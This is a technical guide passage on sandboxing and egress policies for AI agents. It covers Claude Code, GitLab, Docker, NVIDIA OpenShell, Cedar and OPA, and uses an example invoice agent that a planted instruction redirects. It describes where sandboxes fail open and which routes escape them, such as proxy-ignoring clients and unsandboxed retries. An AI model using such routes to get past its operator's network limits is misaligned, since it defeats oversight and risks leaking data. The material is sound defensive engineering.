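Products differ in which agent traffic they restrict. Claude Code's sandbox covers only Bash commands and the processes they start. The code editor Zed also limits the hosts that its agent's `fetch` tool can reach, but its sandbox excludes extensions, external agents and ordinary terminal tabs. On Docker's agent platform, *Network policies* restrict what a sandbox can reach, and Docker tells users to configure MCP tools separately.

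Local MCP servers are easy to overlook because they may run on the same machine as the sandbox. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* warns that local MCP configurations and hooks often run outside the sandbox. NVIDIA recommends sandboxing the whole development environment and everything it starts. Anthropic's sandbox package can wrap the entire Claude Code process, so the local MCP servers that Claude Code starts inherit the sandbox's restrictions.

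But if everything is wrapped together, the single allowlist must include the model provider and every host that any local server needs, and a shell command can then reach all of them. If the invoice agent's finance and vendor servers run in separate containers, each can have an allowlist with one host. This takes more work but is better for an agent whose tools have clearly different jobs.

Some tools deliberately run outside the agent's sandbox. In a pattern that Anthropic recommends, an MCP server accepts commands from the agent and passes them to a service outside the sandbox, which holds the secret keys. Isolating the service protects the keys, but the sandbox does not restrict where the service connects.

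Tools hosted by the model provider are harder to control. When the provider runs a web search, the request travels inside the agent's connection to the provider, which the proxy must allow for the model to work. The search is then sent from the provider's machines, so only another encrypted exchange with the model passes through the operator's proxy.

Tools that fetch pages can leak data by accident. InsiderLLM describes a bug report from an agent project whose model called a page-rendering tool 11 times on invented web addresses. The tool fetched all of them, and one address included a fragment of the page the agent was working on. The project's author found no secrets in the addresses. A sandbox around the shell does not restrict a tool like this if the tool runs in the agent runtime.

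### When the sandbox is missing

If a sandbox cannot start, the runtime can either stop (fail closed) or carry on without it (fail open).

As of June 2026, Claude Code by default runs commands without a sandbox if bubblewrap or socat is missing or the platform is unsupported. It shows a warning, but there may be nobody to see it when the agent runs unattended. Setting `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` to `true` prevents Claude Code from starting in these cases.

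Even with this setting, later commands can run outside the sandbox. When a command fails because of the sandbox, Claude Code may retry it outside, normally with the user's approval. An administrator can forbid this by setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to `false`. Commands in `excludedCommands` still run outside, and developers can add to that list even where an administrator manages the other settings. An operator who wants a firm limit therefore needs a further control around the whole machine or container.

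GitLab uses Anthropic's sandbox package to wrap its agent jobs, called flows, which run on machines called runners. According to GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox*, as of November 2026, if the package is missing or lacks the privileges it needs, the flow still runs and the job log shows a warning. None of the configured network rules then apply, so the flow can reach anything the runner can.

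Protection may fail because of a setting on a machine that the project's developers never see. GitLab's hardened image, which runs without administrator rights, needs the runner's host to allow a particular kind of namespace. Anthropic notes that Ubuntu has restricted these namespaces by default since version 24.04. GitLab warns that a flow "can run fine and still be unprotected".

Since version 19.6, an administrator or the owner of a top-level group can require the sandbox. Jobs then fail if the sandbox is unavailable, and individual projects cannot turn off the requirement. But GitLab checks for a command named `srt`, and a project that uses its own image or set-up script controls which program that is. The set-up script also runs before the sandbox starts, and GitLab warns that it can read every variable in the flow's environment, including the access token of the user who triggered the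 flow. GitLab suggests a firewall on the runner or a Kubernetes network policy to limit jobs that run without a sandbox. Either would be worthwhile even when the sandbox is required, because the project cannot replace it.

GitLab's *Agent tool governance* says that an agent receives no tools if the service that works out GitLab's tool rules keeps returning errors, which is the safer way to fail. The Linux sandbox in Bike4Mind, another agent product, also fails this way. If network filtering is on but socat is missing, every sandboxed command fails with an error that names socat.

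Vendors have a reason to fail open, since a forced exit can break legitimate work. On 3 June 2026, flows in new GitLab projects with default settings could not start when the sandbox was active. GitLab's incident report *2026-06-03* (2026) traced this to a configuration change and to the sandbox's proxy, which did not support WebSocket, a protocol for long-lived two-way connections. Many customers would rather have had a working flow that day. For an agent that handles bank details, though, a late invoice is usually much easier to repair than a leak, so its operator should let the work stop rather than let traffic bypass the exit.

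Sandbox software also has flaws, so operators need to keep it up to date. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* records one such flaw as fixed.

### Two set-ups that failed silently

In InsiderLLM's guide of 1 November 2026, Mark Bartlett tested several ways to cut off an agent's network access on his own Ubuntu 24.04 machines, using a stand-in for the agent. Two of them looked right but failed without logging a warning.

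One attempt used systemd, which starts and supervises services on most Linux systems. Bartlett defined the agent as a user unit, a service that an ordinary user can set up, with settings that were supposed to cut the network, but all traffic still got through. ArchWiki, the documentation site of the Arch Linux community, explains that systemd cannot properly sandbox user units, partly because doing so could let users gain extra privileges. This does not affect system units, which an administrator sets up, even if they run under an ordinary user's account. An operator can therefore use a system unit, but should still test it. As McVittie noted in *Bug#1042880* (2023), the systemd manual warns that private networking may be impossible on some systems, and that services should not rely on it alone for security.

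Bartlett's other failure was a firewall rule that accepted traffic from every user except the agent. The rule also refused the last packets of other users' connections, probably because Linux no longer associates those packets with a user once the program has closed its connection. This did not open a route for the agent, but it quietly disrupted traffic that the rule was meant to accept. A rule that refuses only traffic from the agent's account should avoid the problem.

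These are one person's results on one Linux distribution, and other versions may behave differently. But they are a strong reason to test the connection itself, because in the systemd case the configuration looked correct and the agent ran normally.

### A short test

The test needs one permitted host and one forbidden host. For the invoice agent, the permitted host can be `finance.contoso.example`. The forbidden host should be a harmless server that the operator controls, and the requests should contain no real data.

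1. **Check both hosts from outside the sandbox.** Both should answer. Otherwise, an outage could look like a successful block.
2. **Test a shell command.** Have the agent request each host with `curl` through its own shell tool. An ordinary terminal may be outside the sandbox. The permitted request should succeed and the forbidden one should fail. Repeat the forbidden request with `curl --noproxy '*'`, which makes `curl` ignore the proxy settings. It should still fail.
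3. **Test a child process.** Have the agent run a script that starts a second program, and make both requests from that program. Node's `fetch()` is a useful choice for the forbidden request because it ignores the proxy variables by default. For the permitted request, use a program that respects them.
4. **Test each MCP server.** Add a temporary tool that fetches a web address, and have the agent call it once for each host. The request must come from the server's own process, since a shell command on the same machine may be under a different policy. If somebody else runs the server, ask them for its egress policy.

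If the permitted request also fails, the operator has shown only that the connection does not work. If the forbidden request succeeds from the MCP server but not from the shell, the server needs its own limit. In Claude Code, the forbidden request may produce a prompt instead of an immediate refusal. The operator should decline it, because approval adds the host to the allowlist.

An operator should run the test under the same account and from the same image that the agent normally uses. GitLab recommends testing its flows with a test flow that prints its own evidence. The operator should repeat the test after every restart, image change or sandbox update, and remove the temporary tools afterwards.

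## How a proxy matches a request to a network rule

Once all of an agent's traffic goes through one proxy, the proxy has to match each request to a rule using only the parts it can read. With HTTPS, it can read very little at first, because the program encrypts the request before sending it.

### One HTTPS request, step by step

Suppose the invoice agent looks up payment P-1042, which means sending `GET /payments/P-1042` to the finance API. The request typically goes through these steps:

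1. The program sends the proxy an unencrypted message, `CONNECT finance.contoso.example:443`, which asks for a tunnel to that host and port. The message does not include the path or the payment number.
2. The proxy looks for a rule that allows this host and port. If there is none, it refuses.
3. The proxy looks up the IP address behind the name and checks that the agent may connect to it.
4. The proxy connects to that address. It then either copies the encrypted traffic in both directions without reading it, or decrypts each request, checks its method (such as `GET` or `POST`) and path, and encrypts it again for the server.

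A proxy can check the rules before or after it looks up the requested name. NVIDIA OpenShell, a system for running agents in sandboxes, checks the rules first, according to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* (as of November 2026). This order seems better because the name sent in a lookup can leak private data.

A proxy that decrypts traffic may accept the tunnel before it refuses the request inside it. In a Collabnix workshop that demonstrates a refusal in Docker's sandboxes, the proxy first answers `CONNECT` with a 200 status, which normally means success, so that it can inspect the content. A test of the boundary therefore needs to check the response to the request inside the tunnel.

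A program can keep a tunnel open and send many requests through it. If a proxy checks the rules only when the connection opens, it can keep allowing requests after the rule that permitted the connection has changed. When an operator changes the rules on a running OpenShell sandbox, OpenShell closes the connections that began under the old rules, according to NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies*. Most programs reconnect automatically, and OpenShell checks the new connection against the current policy.

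### What the proxy can tell apart

| What the proxy reads | What it can tell apart | What it cannot tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| IP address and port | One server from another | Two sites that share an address |
| Host name and port | The finance API and the upload host | Reading a payment and changing it |
| Method and path | `GET /payments/P-1042` and `POST /payments/P-1042` | Two `POST` requests to one path with different contents |
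| Body | Operations that an API names in the body | A correct account number and a valid one that belongs to somebody else |

Method and path rules depend on the API following the usual conventions. NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference*, as of September 2026, defines read-only access to an ordinary web API as the methods `GET`, `HEAD` and `OPTIONS`. The "Read-only" option in Docker's *Organization network access policies* selects the same three. These methods are not supposed to change anything on the server, but the proxy cannot verify that they don't. A `GET` request can also carry data out in its URL, so a read-only rule does much less to limit what the agent can send to a server than what it can change there.

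Path patterns also differ between products. In OpenShell, `*` can match across a slash, so `/payments/*` covers `/payments/P-1042/approve` as well as `/payments/P-1042`. In Docker's sandboxes, `*` matches only within one path segment, according to Docker's *Policy concepts* as of October 2026. An operator who copies a pattern from Docker to OpenShell may allow more requests than they meant to.

Some APIs receive every operation at the same path. GraphQL, a query language for APIs, usually works this way, so a rule that checks only the path cannot distinguish reading a record from deleting it. OpenShell can parse the body of a GraphQL request, allow queries, which read data, and refuse mutations, which change data. However, some programs send only an identifier for a query stored on the server. The proxy cannot tell from the identifier what the query does, so OpenShell refuses these requests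 by default. An operator can permit them by supplying a trusted list of the stored queries.

OpenShell can also match tool calls to an MCP server by tool name, but as of September 2026 it cannot match their arguments. In the earlier example, a rule that allows the `payment` tool would therefore allow both `read` and `redirect`. The fix is again to split the tool.

### The cost of decryption

To read the method and path, the proxy must pose as the server. It creates a certificate for `finance.contoso.example` and signs it with its own certificate authority (CA), an issuer whose signature confirms a server's identity. A program accepts this certificate only if the CA is on its list of trusted issuers. OpenShell creates a new CA for each sandbox when the sandbox starts, and uses environment variables such as `NODE_EXTRA_CA_CERTS` and `CURL_CA_BUNDLE` to make programs trust it. A separate CA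 for each sandbox is sensible because a stolen signing key would be of little use elsewhere.

Like the proxy variables, these variables only affect programs that read them. A program with its own built-in list of issuers will refuse the connection, and so will one that accepts only a particular certificate. The connection also fails if the server requires a certificate from the client, because the proxy does not have the client's private key. OpenShell lets an operator set `tls: skip` for such a destination, but the proxy then passes the encrypted traffic through unread and cannot apply method or path rules to it.

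The more serious drawback is that the proxy can read everything it decrypts, including access tokens and vendors' bank details. The program can no longer check the real server's certificate, so it depends on the proxy to do so. Anyone who takes over the proxy could read or alter all of this traffic.

OpenShell decrypts HTTPS by default for any destination without `tls: skip`, even if the rule allows requests with any method or path. This lets it add credentials to requests and check the host. A web request normally names its host again inside the tunnel, and a server that runs several sites uses this second name to choose between them. OpenShell refuses the request if the two names or ports differ. This check can also block legitimate programs, such as one that connects to port 8443 but leaves the port out of the second name.

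Decryption is clearly worthwhile for the finance API because the operator can then let the agent read a payment but not redirect it. It is harder to justify for a destination where the operator would allow every request anyway.

### An OpenShell policy for the invoice agent

OpenShell runs its proxy and policy engine in a supervisor, a trusted component outside the sandbox. The operator writes the policy in YAML, a text format for settings. Each entry under `network_policies` has a name, a list of endpoints (hosts and ports) and a list of binaries (the programs that may connect to those endpoints). OpenShell allows a connection only if the destination and the program match the same entry.

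Suppose the invoice agent's tools use two small compiled programs, `finance-client` and `vendor-client`. The network part of the policy could then be:

```yaml
version: 1
network_policies:
  allow_finance:
    name: allow-finance
    endpoints:
      - host: finance.contoso.example
        port: 443
        protocol: rest
        enforcement: enforce
        access: read-only
    binaries:
      - path: /usr/local/bin/finance-client
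  allow_vendors:
    name: allow-vendors
    endpoints:
      - host: vendors.contoso.example
        port: 443
        protocol: rest
        enforcement: enforce
        access: read-only
    binaries:
      - path: /usr/local/bin/vendor-client
```

The agent would also need an entry for its model provider. The setting `protocol: rest` makes OpenShell check the method and path of each request. Without the line `enforcement: enforce`, OpenShell applies request rules in audit mode and would forward a forbidden `POST`. NVIDIA recommends starting in audit mode and switching to enforcement after confirming from the logs that the rules are right.

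A single entry with both hosts and both programs would be shorter, but every program in an entry can reach every endpoint in it. The vendor program could then read payment records, which it does not need.

### How OpenShell identifies the program

When a program opens a connection, a part of OpenShell inside the sandbox identifies the program's executable using `/proc`, where the Linux kernel publishes information about running processes. It sends the executable's identity to the supervisor with the request, according to NVIDIA's *Architecture*. A program cannot gain access by putting a permitted path on its command line, because OpenShell uses command-line paths only for diagnostics.

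The first time OpenShell observes an executable that could authorize a connection, it also records the file's SHA-256 digest, a fingerprint of its contents. If the file later changes, OpenShell refuses its connections. This catches a replaced program but not one that was already malicious when OpenShell recorded its digest. The agent would also have trouble replacing the two programs, because OpenShell makes `/usr` read-only by default.

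A rule can allow programs it doesn't list, because OpenShell also accepts a connection if one of the program's ancestors is on the list, meaning the process that started it or an earlier one in the chain. If `finance-client` starts `curl`, then `curl` can use the finance entry. An operator who lists the agent's own executable therefore gives access to every program the agent starts. NVIDIA's sample policy for read-only access to GitHub lists Claude Code this way. That may be fine for a coding agent, but here it would defeat the purpose of limiting the finance entry to certain programs.

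Similarly, if the finance tool were a Python script, its executable would be `/usr/bin/python3`, and listing that would also admit any other Python script in the sandbox. A library runs inside the program that loads it, so the helper library in `vendor-client` has the same access as the rest of `vendor-client`. Only the host rule stops it from contacting the upload host.

Finally, an agent with a shell may be able to run `finance-client` itself, with arguments it chooses. The rule still helps, because the agent must use a program whose requests the operator designed, but the operator should check what that program accepts.

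### Four requests under the policy

`finance-client` requests a connection to `finance.contoso.example` on port 443. The host, port and program all match `allow-finance`, so the supervisor looks up the address, checks it and decrypts the traffic. The request inside is a read, `GET /payments/P-1042`. `allow-finance` allows `GET`, so the supervisor forwards the request to the finance API.

**A write to the same host.** A planted instruction leads the agent to try to change the payment, so `finance-client` sends `POST /payments/P-1042`. The connection passes the same checks as before because the host and program are the same. After decryption, the supervisor finds that `allow-finance` does not permit `POST`. It returns a 403 ("forbidden") status with a description of the violation.

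If the agent uses its shell to run `curl` against the payment's address, the supervisor refuses the connection because `allow-finance` lists neither `curl` nor the shell that started it. The host is in the policy and `GET` would be an acceptable method, but the supervisor never checks the method. It would also refuse `vendor-client` here, even though `vendor-client` appears elsewhere in the policy.

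The helper library in `vendor-client` tries to contact the unfamiliar upload host. No entry includes that host, so the supervisor refuses the connection without looking up its address. OpenShell shows the blocked request to the operator, who can approve it. Approval adds the host to the sandbox's policy until someone destroys and recreates the sandbox, so the operator should find out what the host is first.

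Audit mode would change the outcome of only the second request, because it applies to rules about the content of a request. OpenShell still blocks connections from unlisted programs or to unlisted hosts.

### Addresses that no policy can authorize

OpenShell checks the address a host name leads to as well as the name itself, because whoever controls the name can change the address after an operator has approved the name. An allowed name might then lead to a machine inside the operator's own network. Security engineers call one version of this DNS rebinding, after the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into addresses.

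It always refuses three groups of addresses, whatever the policy contains:

- **Loopback addresses** (`127.0.0.0/8`), which lead back to the machine itself.
- **Link-local addresses** (`169.254.0.0/16`), which work only on the local network segment. They include `169.254.169.254`, where many cloud machines fetch information about themselves, often including temporary credentials.
- **The unspecified address** (`0.0.0.0`), which does not identify any particular machine.

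A policy that tries to allow one of these ranges fails to load.

The proxy treats private addresses, which organizations use for their internal networks, more flexibly. If the policy gives an exact host name, that name is allowed to resolve to a private address. If it uses a wildcard, the operator must also list the permitted addresses in a field called `allowed_ips`. This seems a reasonable compromise, since an operator who types `finance.contoso.example` probably knows it is an internal service, while a wildcard covers names that nobody has looked at.

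The exception for exact names leaves a gap. If someone changes the DNS record for `vendors.contoso.example` to point to a different internal machine, the address check will not block the connection. Adding `allowed_ips` to the entry closes most of this gap for a service with a stable address, but the operator then has to update the policy whenever the address changes.

### Where host rules are weak

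A broad wildcard rule such as `*.contoso.example` would cover both of the invoice agent's APIs. It would also cover `files.contoso.example` if the company later set up a file-sharing site there, without anyone having to approve the change. OpenShell rejects the broadest patterns, such as `*` and `*.com`, when it loads a policy. Docker accepts `**`, which matches every host and is equivalent to its "Open" preset.

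Wildcards are even riskier when OpenShell lets programs look up domain names themselves, as it does for some non-HTTP traffic. NVIDIA warns that a compromised program could send data out in the lookups, even without making a connection. OpenShell logs these lookups when they fail, but NVIDIA acknowledges that logging does not stop data from leaving this way.

**Shared hosting.** A reputable company's domain can serve content from anyone. According to Docker's *Local policy*, as of August 2026, the "Balanced" preset allows `*.blob.core.windows.net`, the domain for Microsoft's Azure Blob Storage. Each customer's storage account has its own name under this domain, so the rule covers an attacker's account as well as the operator's. If the upload link in the invoice agent's document pointed to an attacker's account there, the preset would allow the connection.

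An operator can fix this by listing the exact name of their own storage account. On a site such as GitHub, all users share the same host name, so the operator needs a rule about the path instead, such as one that allows only requests to the company's own repositories. The proxy must decrypt the traffic to apply that rule.

Checking the address gives no protection if an approved name later leads to somebody else's public server. This can happen when a company stops using a cloud service but leaves the DNS record in place, and another customer of the same cloud receives the abandoned address or account. The rule still matches because the name has not changed, so operators should remove a rule when they retire the service behind it.

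Database connections and SSH, a protocol for controlling remote machines, don't use HTTP, so they have no method or path for a rule to match. The port number doesn't determine the protocol either. NVIDIA gives the example of the "Personal" setting in NemoClaw, a companion product to OpenShell. It allows connections to any host on ports 80 and 443, the usual ports for web traffic, if every address the host's name resolves to is in a permitted range. Programs can send any kind of traffic through those ports under this rule.

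Many database programs can't use an HTTP proxy, so they never send a `CONNECT` message with the host name. They look up the name and then connect to a numeric address. To apply a host rule, OpenShell answers the lookup with a made-up address and records the name and real addresses it stands for. When the program connects to the made-up address, OpenShell recovers the name, checks the program and port against the policy, and connects only to one of the recorded real addresses. A program that skips the lookup and tries a real address directly gets no access.

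This method enforces a host rule, but it doesn't show what commands the program sends to the database. OpenShell has a setting for SQL, the language most databases use, but NVIDIA advises against relying on it because OpenShell does not fully parse SQL. It is better to give the agent a database account that can only read the tables it needs.

### Docker's routes out of the sandbox

Docker's sandboxes handle outbound traffic in several ways, and the route determines which rules Docker can apply. Docker's *Monitoring policies* lists the routes as they appear in its log, as of June 2026. The three main ones are:

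| Route | Traffic that takes it | What Docker can enforce |
|---|---|---|
| `forward` | Web requests sent to the proxy | Rules about the host, method and path |
| `transparent` | Connections that Docker intercepts on their way out | Rules about the host |
| `network` | Traffic that is not HTTP | Rules about the address and port, for TCP connections |

TCP is the protocol underneath most web, database and SSH connections. For raw TCP connections in a local policy, the operator allows a destination by its numeric address and port, such as `10.1.2.3:22`, and has to edit the rule if the server's address changes. In June 2026 Docker blocked all UDP, a simpler protocol often used for video calls and name lookups. By October it had added an experimental setting to allow outbound UDP.

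The difference between the first two routes can cause confusing failures. If a rule depends on the method or path, Docker blocks any connection it handles transparently, because it cannot inspect the request inside. Suppose one of the invoice agent's tools uses Node's `fetch()` and so ignores the proxy variables. Its connections would presumably take the transparent route and work normally under a rule that allows the whole finance host. If the operator replaced that rule with one that allowed only `GET`, the tool would stop working, even for reads. The operator should then make the tool use the proxy rather than restore the broader rule.

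Docker's log has two more routes. The `forward-bypass` route goes through the same proxy as `forward`, but the proxy adds no credentials. The `browser-open` route appears when a program in the sandbox requests to open a web address in the user's browser. Docker first checks the address against the policy, but the page then loads outside the sandbox, so the sandbox's rules no longer limit what the page contacts.

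Docker's rules can reproduce most of the invoice agent's OpenShell policy. An HTTP rule that allows only read-only methods on `finance.contoso.example` would permit the first request and refuse the second, provided no broader rule also allowed the host. Default deny would refuse the fourth. But a Docker network rule has no field for the calling program, so the third request, from `curl`, would succeed. The OpenShell rule is therefore an advantage mainly when the agent has a shell, because an agent without one has no easy way to run `curl`.

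Docker's `sbx policy check network` command checks whether the current policy would allow a destination. An operator can run it in advance to quickly catch a mistyped host or an unexpectedly broad wildcard. The command doesn't run the agent's tool, so it cannot show which route the tool's traffic will take.

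## Which rule allowed the call when several apply

The invoice agent's two network rules never overlap, because each covers one exact host. In longer policies, rules usually overlap. Suppose a colleague adds a third rule, `allow-contoso`, for `*.contoso.example`, so that the agent can reach a new internal service. A request to the finance API now matches both `allow-finance` and `allow-contoso`, and a log that records only one rule name will omit the other.

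### Why neither rule is the cause

For a request *q*, let *A(q)* be the set of allow rules that match it, and *D(q)* the set of deny rules that match it. Many policy engines follow a scheme known as deny-wins with default deny:

*allow q if and only if D(q) = ∅ and A(q) ≠ ∅*

A single matching deny rule blocks the request, however many allow rules also match. The engine also refuses a request that matches nothing.

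One way to test whether a rule caused a decision is to remove it and see whether the outcome changes. If *A(q)* contains only `allow-finance`, removing that rule empties the set and the engine refuses the request. If *A(q)* contains both rules, removing either one doesn't change the outcome, because the other still allows the call.

If the log records `allow-finance` as the reason, an operator who wants to withdraw access may delete that rule and assume the agent is blocked, but the agent can still reach the finance API under `allow-contoso`. To block it, the operator has to remove every rule in *A(q)* or add one deny rule.

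An allow rule's name may not fully explain why a call passed, because the formula also requires *D(q)* to be empty. A call can start to pass because someone deleted a deny rule. If that happened yesterday, the log entry will still show only an allow rule, which may have been in the file for a year, and an investigator will find the deletion only by comparing versions of the policy. The policy version is therefore worth logging with each decision.

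### Stopping at the first match

An engine can avoid the ambiguity by treating its rules as an ordered list in which the first rule that matches the call decides. Microsoft Azure's *Control egress*, which documents a sandbox service separate from Foundry, states, "The first matching rule wins."

Every request that matches anything then has exactly one deciding rule. Removing that rule may still not change the outcome, because the next matching rule takes over. The order of the list determines which rule appears in the log. With `allow-contoso` at the top, the log records every call to the finance and vendor APIs as `allow-contoso`, and the two specific rules never appear. Moving it to the bottom makes the log much more useful without changing the agent's access.

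Once the list contains deny rules, the order can also change access. If `allow-contoso` comes before a rule that denies `files.contoso.example`, the deny rule never takes effect. But first-match lists can express exceptions that deny-wins cannot. An operator can allow the finance API first and then deny `*.contoso.example`. Under deny-wins, the second rule would block the finance API as well. Progent, described earlier, puts its forbid rules before its allow rules and takes the first match, which produces the same decisions as deny-wins but with a single deciding rule.

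In Microsoft Azure's sandboxes, the rule that allowed a call may be one that changes the request's headers, which someone reviewing the policy for permissions could easily miss. Such a rule has the action `Transform` instead of `Allow` or `Deny`. Azure's sample policy denies by default, and its only rule adds a header to `GET` requests for one path on a test site. Presumably the rule also allows those requests, since the header would otherwise be pointless.

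Azure's audit view shows the decision, time and host for each connection, and a sample script also prints the method and path. The documented fields don't include the rule, so the operator has to find the first matching rule in the policy that was in force at the time.

It would be natural to assume that Foundry also stops at the first match, because Imam describes its egress policy as a "named, ordered" set of rules. But an ordered list does not by itself show when evaluation stops, and the behaviour of Azure's other sandboxes is not proof. The invoice agent's policy works the same way in either case, since no request can match both of its exact hosts. An operator who plans to add overlapping rules should test this first. If the policy accepts deny rules, two runs against a harmless test host are enough:

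| Order of the two rules for the test host | If the first match wins | If deny wins | If the last match wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny, then allow | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |
| Allow, then deny | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |

The test needs enforcement switched on, because audit mode would let both requests through.

### Reporting every match in Cedar

Cedar, an open-source policy language and engine from Amazon, calls its rules policies, and each one either permits or forbids. Cedar evaluates every policy against each request, then allows the request only if at least one policy permits it and none forbids it. It reports every policy that decided the outcome.

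Cedar returns a list of "determining policies" with each decision. For an Allow, the list contains every permit policy that matched, which is the whole of *A(q)*. For a Deny, it contains the forbid policies that matched, or is empty if the request was denied by default. AWS confirms in its definition of the term that several matching permits give several determining policies. In the source code of Cedar's core library, version 4.11.0, the authorizer loops through the whole policy set and collects the matching permits and forbids in separate lists.

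For the finance request, Cedar would report both `allow-finance` and `allow-contoso`. An operator who wanted to withdraw access would see that two rules grant it. An auditor would see that somebody had approved this exact host and that the call would have been allowed without the wildcard.

According to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, Bedrock AgentCore, a platform for running agents, checks tool calls against Cedar policies whose conditions can refer to a tool's parameters. An operator could therefore permit the `payment` tool only when `action` is `read`, and that rule would appear among the determining policies.

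Cedar's list of determining policies omits any policy that causes an error during evaluation. Cedar skips that policy and decides from the rest. Suppose a forbid policy blocks payments above 1,000, but a call arrives without an amount. Unless the policy first checks that the amount is present, the comparison fails, Cedar skips the policy, and any matching permit allows the payment. The determining policies then include only the permit. Cedar reports the failed policy in a separate list of errors, so a log needs both lists.

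Cedar's developers considered refusing every request when a policy fails. They decided against it because an application that works well with 100 policies could start refusing everything over an error in the 101st. Skipping the failed policy is a reasonable default for a general-purpose engine, and an application can still inspect the errors and make a stricter decision. If a tool moves money, the application should refuse the call when a forbid policy fails. A failed permit policy is less worrying because skipping it can only reduce access.

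### What Open Policy Agent logs

Open Policy Agent (OPA) is another general-purpose engine, whose policies are small programs that can return any value. According to OPA's *Decision Logs*, each log event includes the policy path an application queried, the input, the result, and the revision of the policy bundle (the package of rules OPA had loaded). In the sample event, an application queries `http/example/authz/allow` about a `GET` request for `/salary/bob`. The result is `true`, but the event does not identify the rule that made it true.

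OPA can add this information in a field called `ids`, but only for rules that the policy's author has given an identifier. If `allow-contoso` has an identifier and `allow-finance` does not, the field lists only `allow-contoso`, even if both matched. The field also reflects which rules OPA successfully evaluated, and these may differ from *A(q)*. A helper rule that only parses a host name could presumably appear there, and an engine that stops once it has an answer may never evaluate the second allow rule.

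A more dependable method is to make the matching rules part of the result:

```rego
package egress

allowed_by contains "allow-finance" if input.host == "finance.contoso.example"
allowed_by contains "allow-contoso" if endswith(input.host, ".contoso.example")

decision := {"allow": count(allowed_by) > 0, "rules": allowed_by}
```

The application queries `decision` and acts on `allow`. For the finance API, `rules` contains both names, and OPA logs them as part of the result. A real policy would collect its deny rules the same way and require that set to be empty.

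An investigator can also recover *A(q)* by using the bundle revision to find the exact policy, then running the request again with the same input and testing each rule. This works only if nothing else affected the decision. An Open Policy Agent (OPA) policy may, for example, fetch data from another server during evaluation. OPA can log such results for replay, but it drops them from an event that would exceed the upload limit. Replay is a useful fallback, but it is safer to log the matching rules when the engine makes the decision.

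### Docker's example with one more rule

Docker also uses deny-wins with default deny. In an example from Docker's *Organization policies*, a company has one policy for everyone and another for its Data team. The organization-wide policy allows `git.example.com` and denies `paste.example.com`. The Data team's policy allows `packages.example.com` and `paste.example.com`.

Docker combines the rules from every policy that applies to a person. Members of the Data team can reach the git and packages hosts, while everyone else can reach only the git host. Nobody can reach the paste host, because a team's allow rule cannot override the organization's deny rule. Docker blocks everything else by default.

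Suppose the Data team adds a rule for `*.example.com`. The table gives each rule a short name and shows what two kinds of log would contain for a team member. The first-match column assumes a hypothetical engine that checks the organization's rules before the team's and the wildcard last.

| Destination | Matching allow rules | Matching deny rules | Outcome | First-match log | Log of all determining rules |
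|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `git.example.com` | `org-git`, `team-all` | None | Allowed | `org-git` | `org-git`, `team-all` |
| `packages.example.com` | `team-packages`, `team-all` | None | Allowed | `team-packages` | `team-packages`, `team-all` |
| `paste.example.com` | `team-paste`, `team-all` | `org-no-paste` | Blocked | `org-no-paste` | `org-no-paste` |
| `wiki.example.com` | `team-all` | None | Allowed | `team-all` | `team-all` |

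The new rule changes the outcome only for hosts like the wiki, which default deny used to block. If the first-match engine checked the team's rules first, it would also allow the paste host, but rule order makes no difference under deny-wins.

Docker's log uses a third method. Docker's *record reference*, whose sample records date from September and October 2026, lists a single field in each record for the matching rule, `policy_rule`, but does not specify which rule goes there when several allow the request. For the git host, the field could contain `org-git` or `team-all`. An auditor who saw `team-all` might conclude that the team had opened the host for itself, when the organization had approved it for everyone.

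An operator should therefore read the field as one rule that allowed the call, possibly one of several. The surest remedy is to remove overlaps from the policy. Otherwise, the operator can check the policy for other matching rules before concluding who approved a destination. That check has to account for the person's team membership at the time of the call, since it determines which policies Docker pooled.

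### When an extra allow rule blocks a call

Docker lets an administrator require approval for everything a policy allows. The sandbox then cannot reach those destinations until the developer approves each one. If several policies allow a destination and any of them requires approval, the request needs approval.

Suppose the organization-wide policy allows the git host without approval, and the Data team adds an allow rule, `team-all`, to its own policy, which requires approval. `team-all` also matches the git host, so Docker blocks a team member's next request to that host and asks for approval, although the same request passed before the team added the rule.

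The earlier formula needs another condition. Let *R(q)* be the rules in *A(q)* that belong to policies requiring approval. Docker allows *q* if

*D(q) = ∅, A(q) ≠ ∅, and either R(q) = ∅ or the developer has approved the destination*

A new allow rule normally can only widen access, but here it can also narrow access by adding to *R(q)*. A log entry that gives only `org-git` as the matching rule would not show a developer why a permitted host needs approval. Naming `team-all` would be more useful, because removing that rule would restore direct access.

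### Organization, local and kit rules

A developer's machine can hold rules from two other sources. Developers write local rules themselves, and kits, which are configurations that a sandbox can use, may add their own. Without an organization policy, the local and kit rules decide what a sandbox can reach. When Docker enforces an organization policy for the developer, the sources have different powers:

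| Source of the rule | Can it grant access? | Can it block access? |
|---|---|---|
| Organization | Yes | Yes |
| Local | No | Yes |
| Kit | No | Yes |

In the earlier notation, *A(q)* contains only the organization's allow rules, while *D(q)* contains matching deny rules from all three sources. This arrangement is good because a developer can make a sandbox stricter but not looser. It covers only network access, since local and kit rules do not apply to files or MCP servers.

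Organization policies cover only members with a particular licence, and a policy may apply only to certain teams, so the same local allow rule can be active for one developer and inactive for another. If the log shows that an ordinary local rule allowed a call, the investigator should first ask why the organization's policy was not in force.

Docker's hosted sandboxes instead pool the allow rules from all the policies that apply. The "Open" preset, which allows every host, applies by default, though users can turn it off. While "Open" is on, only explicit deny rules reduce access. Adding a narrower allow policy doesn't, because any host it leaves out still matches "Open".

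GitLab merges rules from different owners before the sandbox starts. It always adds a project's denied domains to the administrator's, but adds the project's allowed domains only if the administrator lets projects extend the allowed list. In GitLab's sample job log, the resulting settings file has one list of allowed domains, with no rule names or owners. Even an engine that reported every match could identify only a pattern in this list. To find out who allowed a host, an investigator would have to check the administrator's settings and the project's file.

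### Why a stored approval stays active

Docker's local allow rules become inactive under an organization policy, except those created when a developer approves a destination. Docker stores each approval as a rule on that developer's machine.

Docker's reason is that the approval does not grant new access. The organization has already allowed the destination on the condition that a person confirms it, and the stored rule records that confirmation. If the organization never allowed the destination, an approval cannot open it. A developer also cannot avoid the confirmation by adding an ordinary local allow rule, because Docker does not count that as an approval.

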